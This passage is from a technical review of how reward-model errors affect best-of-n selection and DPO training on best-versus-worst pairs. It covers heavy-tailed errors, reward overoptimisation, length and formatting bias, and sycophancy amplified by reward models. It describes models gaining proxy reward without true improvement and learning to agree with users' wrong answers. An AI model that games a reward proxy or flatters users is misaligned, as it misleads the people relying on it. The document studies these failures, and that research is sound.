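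Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied which errors make the decline possible. In one setting, they select every response whose score exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average quality of the selected responses returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the errors have light tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit. For reinforcement learning, they prove that heavy tails can make the usual safeguard fail. That safeguard is a penalty on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a trained model's outputs have moved from the original model's. With heavy-tailed errors, some models can get an enormous proxy reward while barely differing from the original model and performing no better.

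Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the reward models they tested. They had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 short responses and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The scores looked roughly normal, with a longer tail on the low side. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found only small gains. Light-tailed scores make light-tailed errors likely, though Kwa and colleagues also expect real errors to depend on quality, contrary to an assumption in some of their theorems.

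Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that a Rényi penalty, which punishes large departures from the original model more strongly than KL does, keeps the expected reward within bounds even when the tails are heavy. They also show that the highest of n draws grows at most in proportion to (ln n)^(1/θ), where θ is 2 for normal-like tails and below 1 for heavy ones. Heavier tails therefore allow the score gap to widen faster as n increases, even when true quality does not improve.

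### What simulations and real reward models show

Gui and colleagues tested their theory on 162 simulated combinations of quality distribution, error distribution and correlation between score and quality, each with 20,000 sets of 512 candidates. With normal errors, no combination showed a decline. In the main group of 54, where quality was bounded and uniform, t-distributed errors with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom produced a decline at all six correlations. A better reward model delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the best n from 12 to 32 and reduced the later loss by about 40%.

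Real reward models did much better than the worst simulations. Gui and colleagues took public pools of 32 responses per prompt from four language models, covering mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction-following and code. They scored the pools with 13 reward models, giving 65 combinations of task and reward model. In 59 of them, the four top-scored responses were right more often than average. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. None involved ArmoRM, one of the 13 and the reward model that Meng and colleagues switched to for their preference pairs.

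On code, the program that Starling-7B scored highest out of 32 was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a random one. With Eurus-7B, accuracy peaked when the top-scored program was chosen from 2 programs and was 5.9 points lower when it was chosen from 32. Highly rated wrong programs were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to parse correctly and include documentation. Eurus-7B's top-scored programs were better than average when Llama-3-8B had written them and worse than average when Claude 3 Haiku had.

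These six reward models were poor judges of code in general, which weakens the case that their top scores are especially unreliable. None ranked more than 54% of pairs correctly on the task, and Starling-7B ranked only 39% correctly, worse than guessing. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted which combinations would benefit from a smaller n almost as well as a direct check of the top scores. Choosing n on half of the prompts and applying it to the other half raised accuracy on the six combinations by 9.2 points compared with n = 32.

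The only clear failure outside code came from a change of format. When Gui and colleagues gave the Tülu 3 reward model mathematics answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6 points by n = 256. When they instead replaced each question with a placeholder, which kept the usual question-and-answer layout, accuracy no longer declined significantly. A scoring script that formats its input wrongly could therefore make the highest scores unreliable in a reward model that otherwise works.

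Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found that uneven variance is common. They used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. For three pairings of dataset and language model, they summarized the scores each reward model gave to right and wrong answers. Right answers had the higher average score in all 18 cases, but wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. This matches the two-type example, with right answers as type A and wrong answers as type B.

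Despite this, accuracy over all the problems kept rising. With one 8-billion-parameter reward model, it went from 33% at n = 32 to 39% at n = 8,192. On the subset of problems where selection backfired, it fell from 16% to 5%. The theory explains how both can happen. If μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of right answers, and μ_w and σ_w those of wrong answers, the highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at roughly:

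n* = exp[ (μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)² ]

This number is very sensitive to its inputs. Yano and colleagues' published averages for the same reward model on harder mathematics problems give a crossover near n = 25,000, while their averages for another reward model, RAMO, on school mathematics give a crossover near n = 20. For the two-type example, the formula gives about 1, which fits its early decline. These estimates are rough because they pool many problems and treat skewed scores as normal, but they show why the same pattern of variance can be harmless for one reward model and damaging for another.

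Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, give a theoretical reason for the good results at moderate n. They measure a reward model's error by how often it misjudges pairs of typical responses, and success by win rate, the chance of beating a response from the original model. If the pairwise error is small and n is well chosen, best-of-n is optimal in win rate. With a very large n, it can still select bad responses. Their result covers only the quality of the chosen response, so it doesn't guarantee a large true gap within pairs.

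### Accuracy among very good responses

Choosing among several excellent responses is harder than telling a good one from a bad one. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this for rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria that a language model checks to produce a score. The rubrics agreed with a stronger judge on 40% to 49% of response pairs from Qwen3-8B, depending on how the rubric was made, and on 66% to 70% of pairs from the weaker base version of that model.

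Part of the difference comes from ties, which Zhang and colleagues counted as errors. Ties are likely when two strong responses meet the same criteria, so figures below 50% don't mean that the rubrics scored the worse response higher. When building pairs, a tie at the top lowers the chosen response's true quality somewhat but doesn't favour any particular fault.

Another language model wrote better rubrics when it compared strong responses while writing them. Four comparisons between strong responses raised the rubrics' accuracy on the stronger pairs from 40% to 49%, while a single comparison between weaker responses raised it to 42%. Models trained with the more refined rubrics also improved for longer before their quality declined.

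Zhang and colleagues argue that accuracy at the top matters most for reinforcement learning, because training with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each response by an exponential of its reward. In their calculations, a reward model that ordered only the best tenth of responses correctly performed almost as well as a perfect one. This doesn't hold for best-versus-worst pairs, because the weights in the formula for the true gap are as large at the bottom as at the top. A reward model that scrambled the lower nine-tenths would often select good responses as the rejected ones.

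### What is known about the lowest scores

Best-of-n keeps only the highest-scoring response, so experiments on it don't directly show which responses score lowest. Most of the evidence about those responses comes from studies of other questions.

Some of the evidence about the lowest-scored response is reassuring. In the data from Yano and colleagues, wrong answers usually have a lower average score and a larger variance, and both make it more likely that the lowest-scored response is wrong. For the highest-scored response, the lower average makes a wrong answer less likely, while the larger variance makes one more likely. The rubrics that Zhang and colleagues tested were also more accurate on the weaker pairs, although those pairs came from a weaker model, not from the lowest-scored responses of a strong one.

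Yano and colleagues compared the lengths of the upper and lower tails of the score distributions. For right answers, the lower tail was longer in 14 of the 18 cases, so some right answers score far below the rest. Kwa and colleagues saw a similar skew in Starling's scores. A right answer might score that badly because it is oddly formatted, very short or in an unexpected language. With a reward model that has this weakness, the rejected response would sometimes be a good one. The skew doesn't show how often that happens, because a wrong answer may score even lower than a very low-scoring right one.

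Existing pools of responses, such as those Gui and colleagues used, are enough to estimate the whole calibration curve if they include several scored responses per prompt and a record of which are correct. At each n, the true gap is the proportion of correct answers among the highest-scored responses minus the proportion among the lowest-scored ones. Open-ended writing has no such record, so estimating the lower end of the curve would require people to grade responses that a developer normally uses only as bad examples.

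## What preference training learns from the errors in selected pairs

The DPO loss doesn't use the reward model's scores, so a scoring error affects the trained model only by changing which responses end up in the pairs. If the errors favour the same feature on many prompts, the model learns that feature, while unrelated errors largely cancel out.

### How a pair changes the model

Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, write out what a single pair contributes to a DPO update. The model's weights move in the direction:

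β σ(−m) [ ∇log π(y_c | x) − ∇log π(y_r | x) ]

The first term in the brackets is the change in weights that most quickly raises the log-probability of the chosen response. The second term does the same for the rejected response, but the minus sign reverses it. The margin m, which is the quantity inside the logistic function in the DPO loss, measures how far the model has already separated the two responses. At the start of training, m is 0 for every pair, so σ(−m) is ½.

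To see what this does to length, suppose the model had only one adjustable number, θ, and multiplied the probability of each response by exp(θ × length) before rescaling. The log-probability of a response would then rise with θ at a rate equal to its length minus the average length. Subtracting the rejected response from the chosen one cancels the average, so the first push on θ is:

(β / 2) × (length of chosen response − length of rejected response)

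Over a whole dataset, the initial push on length is β/2 times the average length difference. The same reasoning applies to any other feature the model can increase on all prompts at once, such as bulleted lists or agreement with the user.

### Random and systematic errors

Random errors here are those unrelated to any feature shared across prompts, even though the reward model would usually repeat the same error if it scored the same text again. It might overrate one response for an unusual metaphor and a response to the next prompt for mentioning a particular town. Training on the first pair makes the metaphor more likely on that prompt, but the other pairs don't teach the trained model to use metaphors in general. The average push from such errors shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of pairs, N, grows.

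Systematic errors in the reward model's scores depend on a shared feature, so they push training in the same direction on most prompts. Collecting more pairs makes the average push more precise but doesn't reduce it.

Experiments with random label noise support the first half of this account. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models scored 80.4% on RewardBench, a test of ranking accuracy, when trained with 25% random labels, and 75.7% with 50%. Accuracy fell to 53.2%, close to chance, only when all the labels were random. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 preference labels, but the predicted scaling trend still appeared, with a slightly looser fit. The paper suggests that more samples are needed for the noise to average out. Best-versus-worst pairs should be easier to learn from in this respect, since only about 8% of their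 labels are wrong at n = 5 when reliability is 0.5.

Systematic errors are harder to remove. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that they shift a trained model in a consistent direction, which standard training doesn't correct. *DeDPO* (2026), which studies image generators, found that an AI annotator disagreed with people in identifiable patterns, so it used a small set of human labels to correct for them. Methods that look for disagreement among annotators can miss systematic errors. *BA-DPO* (2026) tested Group-DRO, a method for handling differences between groups of annotators, on human preference data with a length bias. Group-DRO changed neither the length of the model's answers nor the measured bias, because the annotators shared the bias.

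### The length calculation

Let r be the correlation between score and length among responses to the same prompt, and let σ_L be the standard deviation of length. If scores are normal and average length changes in a straight line with score, the top-scored response is rκ_nσ_L longer than average and the bottom-scored one is shorter by the same amount. The average length difference within a pair is therefore:

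2rκ_nσ_L

Take a correlation of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 100 tokens. If length is also normal, the results are:

| n | Average length difference | Pairs in which the chosen response is longer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 tokens | 60% |
| 5 | 70 tokens | 69% |
| 10 | 92 tokens | 75% |
| 200 | 165 tokens | 89% |

At n = 5, the length difference averages 70 tokens but has a standard deviation of about 137 tokens across pairs, so someone reading a handful of pairs might not notice the bias. Over 10,000 pairs, the standard error of the average is only 1.4 tokens, and the 70-token difference is about fifty times that.

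A feature can have this effect without causing most of the error. Suppose length is unrelated to true quality and reliability is 0.5, as in the earlier worked example. Length then accounts for 9% of the variance in scores and 18% of the variance in errors. At n = 5, the expected error in the score gap is 1.64, of which length contributes 0.30. If the rest of the error is random, only that 0.30 pushes the model in a consistent direction.

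Longer answers are sometimes better, so some of the 70 extra tokens may reflect true quality. We can't tell from the correlation how much of the extra length is a mistake. To find out, we need a measure of quality that doesn't share the reward model's bias.

In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) built best-versus-worst pairs by scoring five responses per prompt with Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model. Across 5,000 prompts, they reported a correlation of 0.31 between score and length. Chosen responses averaged 5,343 characters and rejected ones 4,969, a difference of 7.5%. The longest of the five responses was the chosen one for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. If scores and lengths are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.31, the longest response should be chosen for about 32% of prompts, so the simple model fits these data well.

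Yin and colleagues conclude that length is not the dominant factor in the reward model's decisions. That is fair for individual choices, but training responds to the average difference in length over the whole dataset. That difference would also grow with n. With the same correlation, it would rise from 374 characters to about 880 at n = 200, or 17% of the average response.

### The covariance account

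The length calculation is a special case of what biologists call the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. According to this equation, when selection favours responses with a higher reward, the average of any feature changes in proportion to its covariance with the reward. The breeder's equation applies the same idea to a single inherited trait.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact version for best-of-n. If U is a response's quantile by proxy score and f is any feature, choosing the top-scored of n responses changes the average of f by n Cov(f, U^(n−1)). The same argument applied to the lowest score gives a formula for pairs, which their paper doesn't cover:

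average f of chosen − average f of rejected = n Cov( f, U^(n−1) − (1 − U)^(n−1) )

This is the earlier formula for the true gap, with f replacing true quality. A larger n puts more weight on the extremes, so a feature that is common among very high scores can have a large effect at n = 200 even if its ordinary correlation with the score is near zero.

Training can increase a feature that the reward model doesn't value. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with reinforcement learning in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They altered how much a reward model valued headers, list markers and two other features, then did 54 training runs on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Before the runs, they made two sets of forecasts. One used the covariance between each feature and the change in reward among responses to the same prompt. The other used how far a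 response's score fell when the feature was deleted.

For the two formatting features and length together, the covariance forecast explained 82% of the change after 200 training steps, while the forecast based on each feature's separate effect on the score explained 50%. Most of the difference came from length, for which the forecasts explained 84% and 7%. Wang and colleagues explain that when a reward model gives more reward for headers, responses with headers, which tend to be longer, also score higher, so the trained model learns to write longer responses. A developer who tested a reward model only by padding or trimming responses could miss this effect.

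Better reward models didn't prevent the change in style. Wang and colleagues also replaced the original reward model with three others that had stronger training data or a different base model. With all three, response quality initially rose, as measured by two separate reward models, but the responses also became longer and more heavily formatted.

Their experiments used reinforcement learning, which keeps sampling from the model as it changes. With ordinary DPO, the developer fixes the pairs before training, so the covariances in the data stay as they were in the original model's responses. These covariances accurately describe the first push on the model, but its response to later pushes also depends on how easily it can change each feature. The model needs less new ability to write longer answers or add a list than to reason better.

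### Length, format and agreement in trained models

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence about best-versus-worst pairs. They removed all bold text and lists from the data used to train reward models, then added small amounts of data that favoured those formats. Adding examples equal to 0.7% of the original data raised a reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%, measured on pairs of responses that were identical except for the list. They then used each reward model to build best-versus-worst pairs from five Llama-3-8B-Instruct responses per prompt, and trained on those pairs with DPO.

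All four resulting models used more bold text and more lists than the original model, even the one whose reward model had seen no biased examples and was almost neutral about lists. One explanation, from the covariance account, is that responses with lists may have scored higher for other reasons. Some of those reasons could be legitimate; Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether the responses with lists were actually better.

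They also tested existing reward models, including ArmoRM, which Meng and colleagues used. ArmoRM scored the version with bold text higher in 98% of cases, but the version with a list higher in only 50.5%. A reward model can therefore have an extreme bias toward one kind of formatting and almost none toward another.

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, training on preferences from a GPT-4o judge produced answers about 200 characters longer, on average, than training on pairs that always favoured the larger model's response. The paper attributes the difference to the judge's preference for long answers.

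Training on people's preferences can also make a model's answers longer. In *BA-DPO*, training on pairs judged by human annotators made a model with half a billion parameters write 96 more tokens per answer, and one with 8 billion write 68 more. Best-versus-worst selection increases the average difference between the preferred and rejected answers used in training, but it isn't the original source of such a bias.

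Length bias can also favour short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics problems in which either the right or the wrong answer was wordy. An older model, DeBERTa, picked the right answer 83.7% of the time when it was wordy and 49.5% when it was concise. A newer 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI picked the right answer 56.2% of the time when it was wordy and 81.2% when it was concise. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), the chosen responses were systematically short, and DPO shortened the model's answers from 28 words to 15. The model also gave fewer reasons, because training had made rejected responses that were long and correct less likely.

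A reward model's systematic errors can depend on the prompt, as they do with sycophantic agreement. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses had a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n made sycophancy more common as n increased, and on the others it made it less common.

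Averaging over all prompts would hide part of this pattern. If a model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart, it can learn to agree on one and correct on the other. If it can't, the pushes partly cancel and the larger total determines the direction. Shapira and colleagues also found that a model trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than its starting model, although agreement scored lower on most prompts. The number of prompts alone doesn't explain that result, but the sizes of the reward differences or other parts of the training might.

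### What Bradley–Terry training recovers

The covariance account describes how training first changes the model. A second body of theory describes where training would end with unlimited data and the loss fully minimized. DPO's loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with β log(π / π_ref) as the score, so results about one also apply to the other.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, begin with the simplest case. Suppose that the chosen response comes from a distribution p₊ and the rejected one comes independently from a distribution p₋. Take two particular responses, a and b. The data contain a as chosen and b as rejected with a frequency proportional to p₊(a)p₋(b), and the reverse with a frequency proportional to p₊(b)p₋(a). The odds that a is the chosen one are therefore:

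[ p₊(a) / p₋(a) ] ÷ [ p₊(b) / p₋(b) ]

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of these odds equals the difference between the two scores. Training therefore recovers the score log(p₊ / p₋), apart from an arbitrary constant.

In their paper on best-of-n data, Pukdee and colleagues apply this to a modified version of best-versus-worst pairing. The chosen response is the best of one batch of n, and the rejected response is the worst of a separate batch. Let F be a response's quantile in the ranking that selects the pairs. When no single response is very likely, the learned score is the logarithm of the density for the best of n, nF^(n−1), divided by the density for the worst, n(1 − F)^(n−1):

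(n − 1) log[ F / (1 − F) ]

A response at the median gets a target score of 0. At n = 5, one at the 90th percentile gets 8.8 and one at the 99th gets 18.4. The target score depends on n and on the ranking, not on how far apart two responses are in quality, so the formula spreads out the good responses to a prompt even when they are all almost equally good.

The result is exact only when the chosen and rejected responses come from separate, independent batches. Occasionally, the worst response of one batch ranks above the best of the other, which reverses the pair. At n = 5 this happens in one of every 252 pairs on average. These reversals keep the learned scores finite, because a model completely certain of the ranking would incur a large loss on them. When both responses come from the same batch, as in practice, the chosen one always ranks higher. Widening the margin then always lowers the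 loss, so the loss has no finite optimum. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the learned scores have a fixed maximum size, the difference between the two designs' results shrinks exponentially as n grows.

### When the selector is a reward model

Pukdee and colleagues assume selection by true quality, but their proofs use true quality only to order the responses. The proofs therefore still hold if a reward model selects the pairs and its proxy score replaces true quality. F then becomes the quantile of the proxy score, and training recovers the reward model's ranking, including every error in it.

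Their experiment on real prompts fits this reading. They took Skywork-Reward-V2 as the true reward, used it to select pairs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's responses, and tested the trained reward model against labels based on the same scores. High accuracy in that test means the new model had learned to imitate Skywork's ranking, but it gives no evidence about how well either model ranks true quality.

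The claim that random errors cancel is compatible with the theorem, which assumes enough data to compare the responses to each prompt many times and a model flexible enough to learn a separate score for every response. Under those conditions, training would learn even the accidental preference for a metaphor on one prompt. Real datasets usually contain one pair per prompt, so a model trained on them has to generalize from recurring features and mostly learns the systematic errors. More pairs per prompt, or many passes over the same pairs, would bring training closer to the theorem's conditions, and the model would learn more of the random errors too.

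### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues use two quantities, margin and connectivity, to advise on how to choose n. The margin between two responses is the difference between their target scores, and it grows in proportion to n. When the margin is wide, a learned score can be quite inaccurate and still put the two responses in the right order.

Connectivity measures how well the training pairs cover the test pairs. It is low when two scoring functions can agree on almost every training pair and still disagree on the test pairs. In the simplified designs that Pukdee and colleagues analyze, connectivity can fall exponentially as n grows.

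An experiment on synthetic data paired the best response with an independent random one. Pairs from n = 8 gave more accurate results when there were few pairs, but n = 2 was at least as good with 8,192 pairs and up to 10 percentage points more accurate with 131,072. On real prompts, a smaller n caught up with a larger one but didn't overtake it. Training on 8,192 pairs at n = 2 matched training on 2,048 pairs at n = 16, with half as many sampled responses.

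A wider margin isn't always an advantage with a proxy selector. Suppose two responses are equally good, but scoring errors put one at the 84th percentile and the other at the median. Their target scores differ by 6.6 at n = 5 and by 330 at n = 200. Even the smaller difference implies a 99.9% probability that the first response is better. A larger n makes the target easier to learn, whether the differences are true or false.

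Lower connectivity also makes it harder to separate quality from a feature such as length. In the length calculation, the chosen response is the shorter one in 31% of pairs at n = 5 but only 11% at n = 200. These pairs would teach a model that longer responses don't always score higher.

### The end point for DPO

Setting DPO's score, β log(π / π_ref), equal to the learned target gives the model that would minimize the loss on pairs from separate batches:

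π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × [ F / (1 − F) ]^((n−1)/β)

With n = 5 and β = 0.01, the exponent is 400. F / (1 − F) is 99 for a response at the 99th percentile of proxy scores and 49 for one at the 98th. Training to the optimum would multiply the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's by (99/49)^400, or about 10^122. Nearly all the probability would go to the single response that the reward model scores highest. Raising β to 0.1 reduces the exponent to 40 and the factor to about 10^12, but the outcome is almost the same.

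Sampling only five responses per prompt therefore doesn't limit how far the loss pushes the model into the upper tail of the scores. The chosen responses are only the best of five, but the loss's optimum is far more extreme than best-of-200. If the reward model's highest scores are unreliable, a model trained to that optimum could do badly even though most of its training pairs had the right labels.

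### Why one epoch stops short

Developers often train on preference pairs for a single epoch, or one pass through the data. This stops far short of the optimum, partly because each pair's update is weighted by σ(−m), which shrinks as the model separates the pair and the margin m rises. The weight starts at 0.5 and is below 0.05 at a margin of 3. For independent pairs at n = 5, the average margin at the optimum is 16.7, where the weight is about 0.00000006.

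*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) turns this into a rough rule for where training stops. It assumes that a pair stops having an effect once β σ(−m) falls below some threshold τ, which gives a final margin of log(β/τ − 1). For example, if τ is 0.001 and β is 0.01, the margin stops at 2.2. If β is no more than twice τ, the pair has too little effect to move the model. The paper presents this as an idealized description of a single pair, not a prediction for a whole training run.

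Reaching the optimum would also require enormous changes in probability. With β = 0.01, an average margin of 16.7 means multiplying the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's by about 10^724. In one epoch, the model sees each pair once and takes small steps, so most of the change in that ratio for any pair has to come from what the model learned on other pairs. This again favours features that recur across prompts.

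Wang and colleagues saw a similar shortfall in reinforcement learning. The coefficient that converts covariances into changes in features would have been 200 at the theoretical optimum, but they measured 41 to 49 after 200 steps. In longer runs, the changes levelled off below that optimum. DPO uses a different loss and fixed data, so these numbers don't carry over to it directly.

Stopping early also limits the damage from wrong labels. Houliston and colleagues point out that DPO makes its strongest updates on pairs that the model orders contrary to the label, and many of those may be mislabeled. Suppose that 8% of labels are wrong, that the correctly labeled pairs have reached a margin of 3, and that the mislabeled pairs are at −1. Each mislabeled pair then has about 15 times the weight of a correctly labeled one, and the mislabeled pairs supply more than half of the total weight. Much of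 any further training would go toward fitting those errors. At n = 200 with the same reliability, wrong labels are rare enough that this problem almost disappears, but the larger length difference remains.

Repeated rounds of training remove some of the protection that early stopping provides. In iterative DPO, the developer samples new responses from the updated model and builds new pairs. The updated model often becomes the new reference too, which returns every margin to 0 and every weight to ½, so the same systematic errors can push the model again. Zhang and colleagues compared iterative DPO with ordinary DPO, using a reward model biased towards bold text and lists. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the iterative model used these formats about as much as a model trained once on 60,000. After further rounds on new prompts, it used them much more.

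## Experiments that vary how extreme the training pairs are

More extreme pairs have fewer wrong labels, but they also teach more of whatever the reward model overrates, and only experiments can show which effect is larger. In the most detailed experiment covered here, Xiao and colleagues raised the number of samples per prompt to as many as 400, training a new model on the best-versus-worst pairs each time. Llama-3-8B-Instruct did best with 20 samples per prompt. With more samples, the trained models got worse, mostly because of the rejected responses.

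### From 2 samples per prompt to 400

Xiao and colleagues tested two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, a base model that they first fine-tuned on chat data and the developer's instruct model. Prompts came from UltraFeedback and scores from ArmoRM. Every run used one pair per prompt and one epoch of DPO, so a larger n changed which responses entered the pairs but not the number of pairs.

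The outcome measure was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judge compares the trained model's answers to 805 questions with a reference model's answers. The win rates below are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and are length-controlled, meaning they adjust for the judge's preference for long answers. The middle column gives the expected distance, in standard deviations, of the best and worst scores from the prompt's average if scores are normally distributed.

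| n | Distance from average | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| untrained | – | 23.75% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 31.86% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 45.23% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 46.88% |
| 60 | 2.32 | 42.98% |
| 200 | 2.75 | 43.11% |
| 400 | 2.97 | 42.01% |

(Another table in the paper prints 16.58 for the untrained model. That is the score of a different, trained model, so it looks like a misprint.)

Going from 2 samples to 5 raised the win rate by 13 points. In the earlier worked example, where reliability is 0.5, the same step cuts label error from 25% to 8%. Few wrong labels remain after that, so increasing n further can help less. The other three models gained 1 to 9 points from the same step. With more than 5 samples, the Llama base model fluctuated without improving, the Mistral base model declined, and the Mistral instruct model improved slightly before declining.

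The decline from n = 5 to n = 400 is 3.2 points, which is small compared with the uncertainty in such experiments. Meng and colleagues had reported 48.2% at n = 5 with the same model, reward model and loss, 3 points higher than Xiao and colleagues' own run. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult prompts, the model trained at n = 400 scored 34.5%, compared with the 35.2% that Meng and colleagues reported at n = 5.

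The decline is more credible because the three runs with 60 or more samples all scored between 42% and 43%, below the runs with 5 and 20 samples. SimPO, which uses a different loss, also did poorly at n = 400, scoring 44.6% against the 53.7% that Meng and colleagues reported at n = 5.

### The damage comes from the rejected side

To find out which responses mattered, Xiao and colleagues also tried less extreme ones. For each prompt, they calculated the mean score, μ, and the standard deviation, σ. They then picked seven responses: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to μ + 2σ, μ + σ, μ, μ − σ and μ − 2σ. With 200 samples per prompt, they trained each of the four models on each of the 21 possible pairings, which produced 84 trained models. Pairing μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ did best in most cases.

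They repeated 11 of the pairings on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples. The table orders the results by the size of the score gap, which again assumes that the scores are normally distributed.

| Chosen | Rejected | Score gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| maximum | minimum | 5.9σ | 42.01% |
| maximum | μ − 2σ | 5.0σ | 49.09% |
| μ + 2σ | minimum | 5.0σ | 39.35% |
| maximum | μ − σ | 4.0σ | 48.27% |
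| μ + 2σ | μ − 2σ | 4.0σ | 50.71% |
| maximum | μ | 3.0σ | 48.21% |
| μ + 2σ | μ − σ | 3.0σ | 48.41% |
| maximum | μ + σ | 2.0σ | 42.32% |
| μ + 2σ | μ | 2.0σ | 46.79% |
| maximum | μ + 2σ | 1.0σ | 28.42% |
| μ + 2σ | μ + σ | 1.0σ | 35.15% |

Training on pairs with narrow score gaps worked poorly, as expected from label error. With a reliability of 0.5, about 24% of pairs with a gap of 1σ have the wrong label, compared with 8% at 2σ and 0.2% at 4σ. For gaps between 3σ and 5σ, the win rate stayed between 48% and 51%, except when the rejected response was the lowest-scoring one.

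The two pairings with a gap of about 5σ are the most informative because their results differ by almost 10 points. Pairing the maximum with μ − 2σ gave 49.09%, and pairing μ + 2σ with the minimum gave 39.35%. The width of the gap alone can't explain this difference.

Moving the rejected response from the minimum reward to μ − 2σ raised the win rate by 7 points when the chosen response had the maximum reward and by 11 points when it was at μ + 2σ. Moving the chosen response from the maximum reward to μ + 2σ had no consistent effect. It lowered the win rate by 2.7 points when the rejected response had the minimum reward and raised it by 1.6 points when the rejected response was at μ − 2σ.

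Some of the pairings are rough repeats of one another, so they help show how much the results vary by chance. With 200 samples, the response closest to μ − 3σ or μ − 4σ is usually the minimum. Training on those positions gave 44.10% and 43.61%, against 43.11% for the minimum. At the top, μ + 3σ, μ + 4σ and the maximum gave results within 0.2 points of one another. The pairing of μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ should hardly depend on the size of the pool, but it scored 48.18% with 200 samples and 50.71% with 400. A difference of 2 or 3 points may therefore be chance, but the differences of 7 and 11 points from replacing the minimum are probably not.

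Based on this finding, Xiao and colleagues proposed pairing the best of all n responses with the worst of only five. As n rose from 5 to 200, all four models improved, except for a slight drop in Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. With scores from Skywork, another reward model, performance also rose and then plateaued. Xiao and colleagues describe the worst of five as an approximation of μ − 2σ. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five averages μ − 1.16σ, and reaching an average of μ − 2σ would take about 27 samples, but the table shows that μ − σ works almost as well.

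### How well the winner's curse fits

The winner's curse could explain the decline in several ways, but the results count against some of them. If errors are normal and equally variable across responses, a larger n raises the true gap and the error together. Replacing the minimum with μ − 2σ would then shrink the true gap without increasing the share of the measured gap that is real, so this model does not predict a 7-point improvement.

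Uneven errors could produce a decline, but in the simplest case they affect both the highest and lowest scores. In the earlier example with two types of response, both extremes came mostly from the type with the larger errors. If that had happened here, the highest-scoring response would have made a poor chosen response. But the one-sided recipe kept improving as the chosen response went from the best of 5 to the best of 100 or more. ArmoRM's top scores may contain error, but the responses that received them were still good enough to be worth selecting.

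Xiao and colleagues also point out that the average score of the three top-ranked responses rises with n under both reward models. That is weaker evidence, because the top scores in a larger sample would be higher even if the scores were pure noise.

Length doesn't look like the cause either. The length difference within pairs grows with n, so a model trained at n = 400 might write longer answers. If that were the main change, its length-controlled win rate would have fallen more than its raw win rate. Instead, the raw rate fell more, from 47.86% at n = 5 to 42.04% at n = 400.

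A winner's curse that affects only the lowest scores is still possible. Some good responses may score far below their quality, and the lowest-scored of 400 responses is more likely to be one of them than the lowest-scored of 5. Training on such pairs would make features of good responses less likely. This explanation fits the whole pattern, but so do explanations in which the lowest-scored responses are as bad as their scores suggest.

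### Saturation, overfitting and useless rejected responses

Xiao and colleagues blame saturation. In their argument, the reward model's scores enter the DPO loss as log σ(s_c − s_r), where σ is the logistic function and s_c and s_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. As n grows, the score gap widens, this term flattens out, and the pair has less effect on the model being trained.

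However, DPO gives every pair the same starting weight regardless of its score gap, as Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*.

Even if the scores appeared in the loss, they would be too small to saturate it. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, built best-versus-worst pairs from five Llama-3-8B-Instruct responses to UltraFeedback prompts, using ArmoRM as Xiao and colleagues did. The average score gap was 0.020. If the scores were normally distributed, the gap would be about 0.051 at n = 400. The corresponding weights, 0.495 and 0.487, do not differ meaningfully.

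A different kind of saturation could still occur if extreme pairs are easy to tell apart, because the model's own margin between the two responses would grow quickly and the pair's weight would fall early in training. The training curves are consistent with this. Of the six datasets that used the highest-scoring response as the chosen response, the dataset that paired it with the lowest-scoring response reached the lowest loss.

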